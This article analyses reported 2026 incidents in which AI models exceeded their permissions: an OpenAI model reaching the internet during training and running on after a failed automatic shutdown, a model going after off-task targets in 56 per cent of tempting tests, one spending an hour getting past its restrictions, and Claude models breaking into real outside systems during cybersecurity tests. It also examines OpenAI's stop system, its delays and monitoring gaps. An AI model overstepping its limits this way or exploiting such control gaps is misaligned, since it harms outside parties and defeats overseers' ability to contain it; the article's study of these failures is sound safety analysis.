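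OpenAI also designed a test based on the Hugging Face incident, with very hard tasks and tempting targets outside the assignment. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. This is good evidence of an improvement in that situation, but a model could still behave differently in situations OpenAI hasn't tested.

### Stopping a model in 35 seconds

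The September incident revealed a weakness in OpenAI's ability to stop a model. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed after 11 days.

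In November, OpenAI introduced a central system for stopping models across its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. It is also designed to stop the models if Control Room goes down, whereas a veto or stop button normally does nothing when it breaks. In this respect Control Room works more like a requirement for approval, in which the machine can't continue without a working connection to the people in charge.

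The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to stop the job, not when the model does something wrong. Under OpenAI's August procedure, the alert was meant to arrive within 30 minutes. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the job if they couldn't. Up to an hour could therefore pass before the 35 seconds began. An agent taking 600 actions an hour would complete all 600 in that time, and about six more while the system stopped it.

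OpenAI has since moved training offline, and the work now stops automatically, without anyone having to decide, if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The remaining delay is mostly the time needed to detect the access. In September, detection took up to 15 minutes, which would still allow 150 actions at the same rate.

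The human factors scales mostly leave out the power to stop an action under way, and a Critical rating doesn't specify how quickly a lab must be able to stop a model. OpenAI set a time limit only after a shutdown had failed.

### Anthropic's models outside their tests

Other labs had similar incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that everything was simulated, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a case at Meta that also involved a testing company's configuration error.

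The testers gave the models both the instruction to attack and the connection, but Anthropic did not accept this as a full explanation. It judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. The incidents required both the faulty setup and the models' recklessness, because a correct setup would have contained even a reckless model, and a more careful model would have stopped when the evidence changed. People usually worry that a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, but here the belief in a test made the behaviour worse.

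An agent that runs its own commands in such a test is at level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, whether the target is a copy of a company's network or the company itself. The level describes the authority people granted, and the testers had granted none over real companies. Although defining an operational design domain doesn't keep a system inside it, SAE's concept comes closer to describing what went wrong, since the models were working outside the conditions their testers intended.

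In the OpenAI incidents, the models exceeded their authority by getting past barriers meant to contain them, while in Anthropic's four cases there was no barrier and only the instructions set the limit. Assigning a level of automation assumes that the machine will stay within its permissions, which the models at both companies failed to do.

Approving each action might not be enough to prevent this in long jobs. OpenAI describes a long-running model that spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions to finish a task, where earlier models had given up. According to OpenAI, controls on individual actions can miss the intent of a whole sequence. A level of automation assigned to a single decision has the same limitation, because a reviewer could find each step harmless without seeing what the steps would do together.

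OpenAI and Anthropic drew different conclusions about how much to slow down. In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kinds of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report. Incidents in unusual tests don't refute a claim about safeguards in ordinary use, but they do show that a lab can cause harm outside the company before it has released anything, so its tests need their own safeguards.

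### How common such failures are

Case reports can prove that a failure is possible, but they can't show how often it happens because they leave out the tests in which nothing went wrong. Ten disclosed break-ins in a year would be a rate of one in 1,000 if labs had run 10,000 similar tests, but one in a million if they had run ten million. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* lists a headline about 19 instances in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried attacks in British government testing, but readers can't tell whether 19 is a lot without knowing the number of tests.

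The known cases are also a biased sample. A model's break-in at another company is hard to hide, but a failed attempt may leave only a log entry that nobody reads. Labs choose much of what they disclose, and better monitoring will uncover more incidents even if models behave no worse. The series of disclosures in the summer of 2026 could therefore reflect more failures, more detection or more openness.

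Road crashes have the same problem. The NTSB investigated the night in Tempe when the operator looked away and someone was crossing the road. To estimate the risk, investigators would also have needed records of the trips when she looked away and the road was empty, or when an operator braked in time. For AI agents, labs would have to publish how many tests they ran, under what conditions, and how many attempts their barriers stopped. OpenAI's figure of 56 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol is a true rate, but it comes from tests designed to tempt the model, with the normal safeguards off, so it can't be applied to the model's everyday work.
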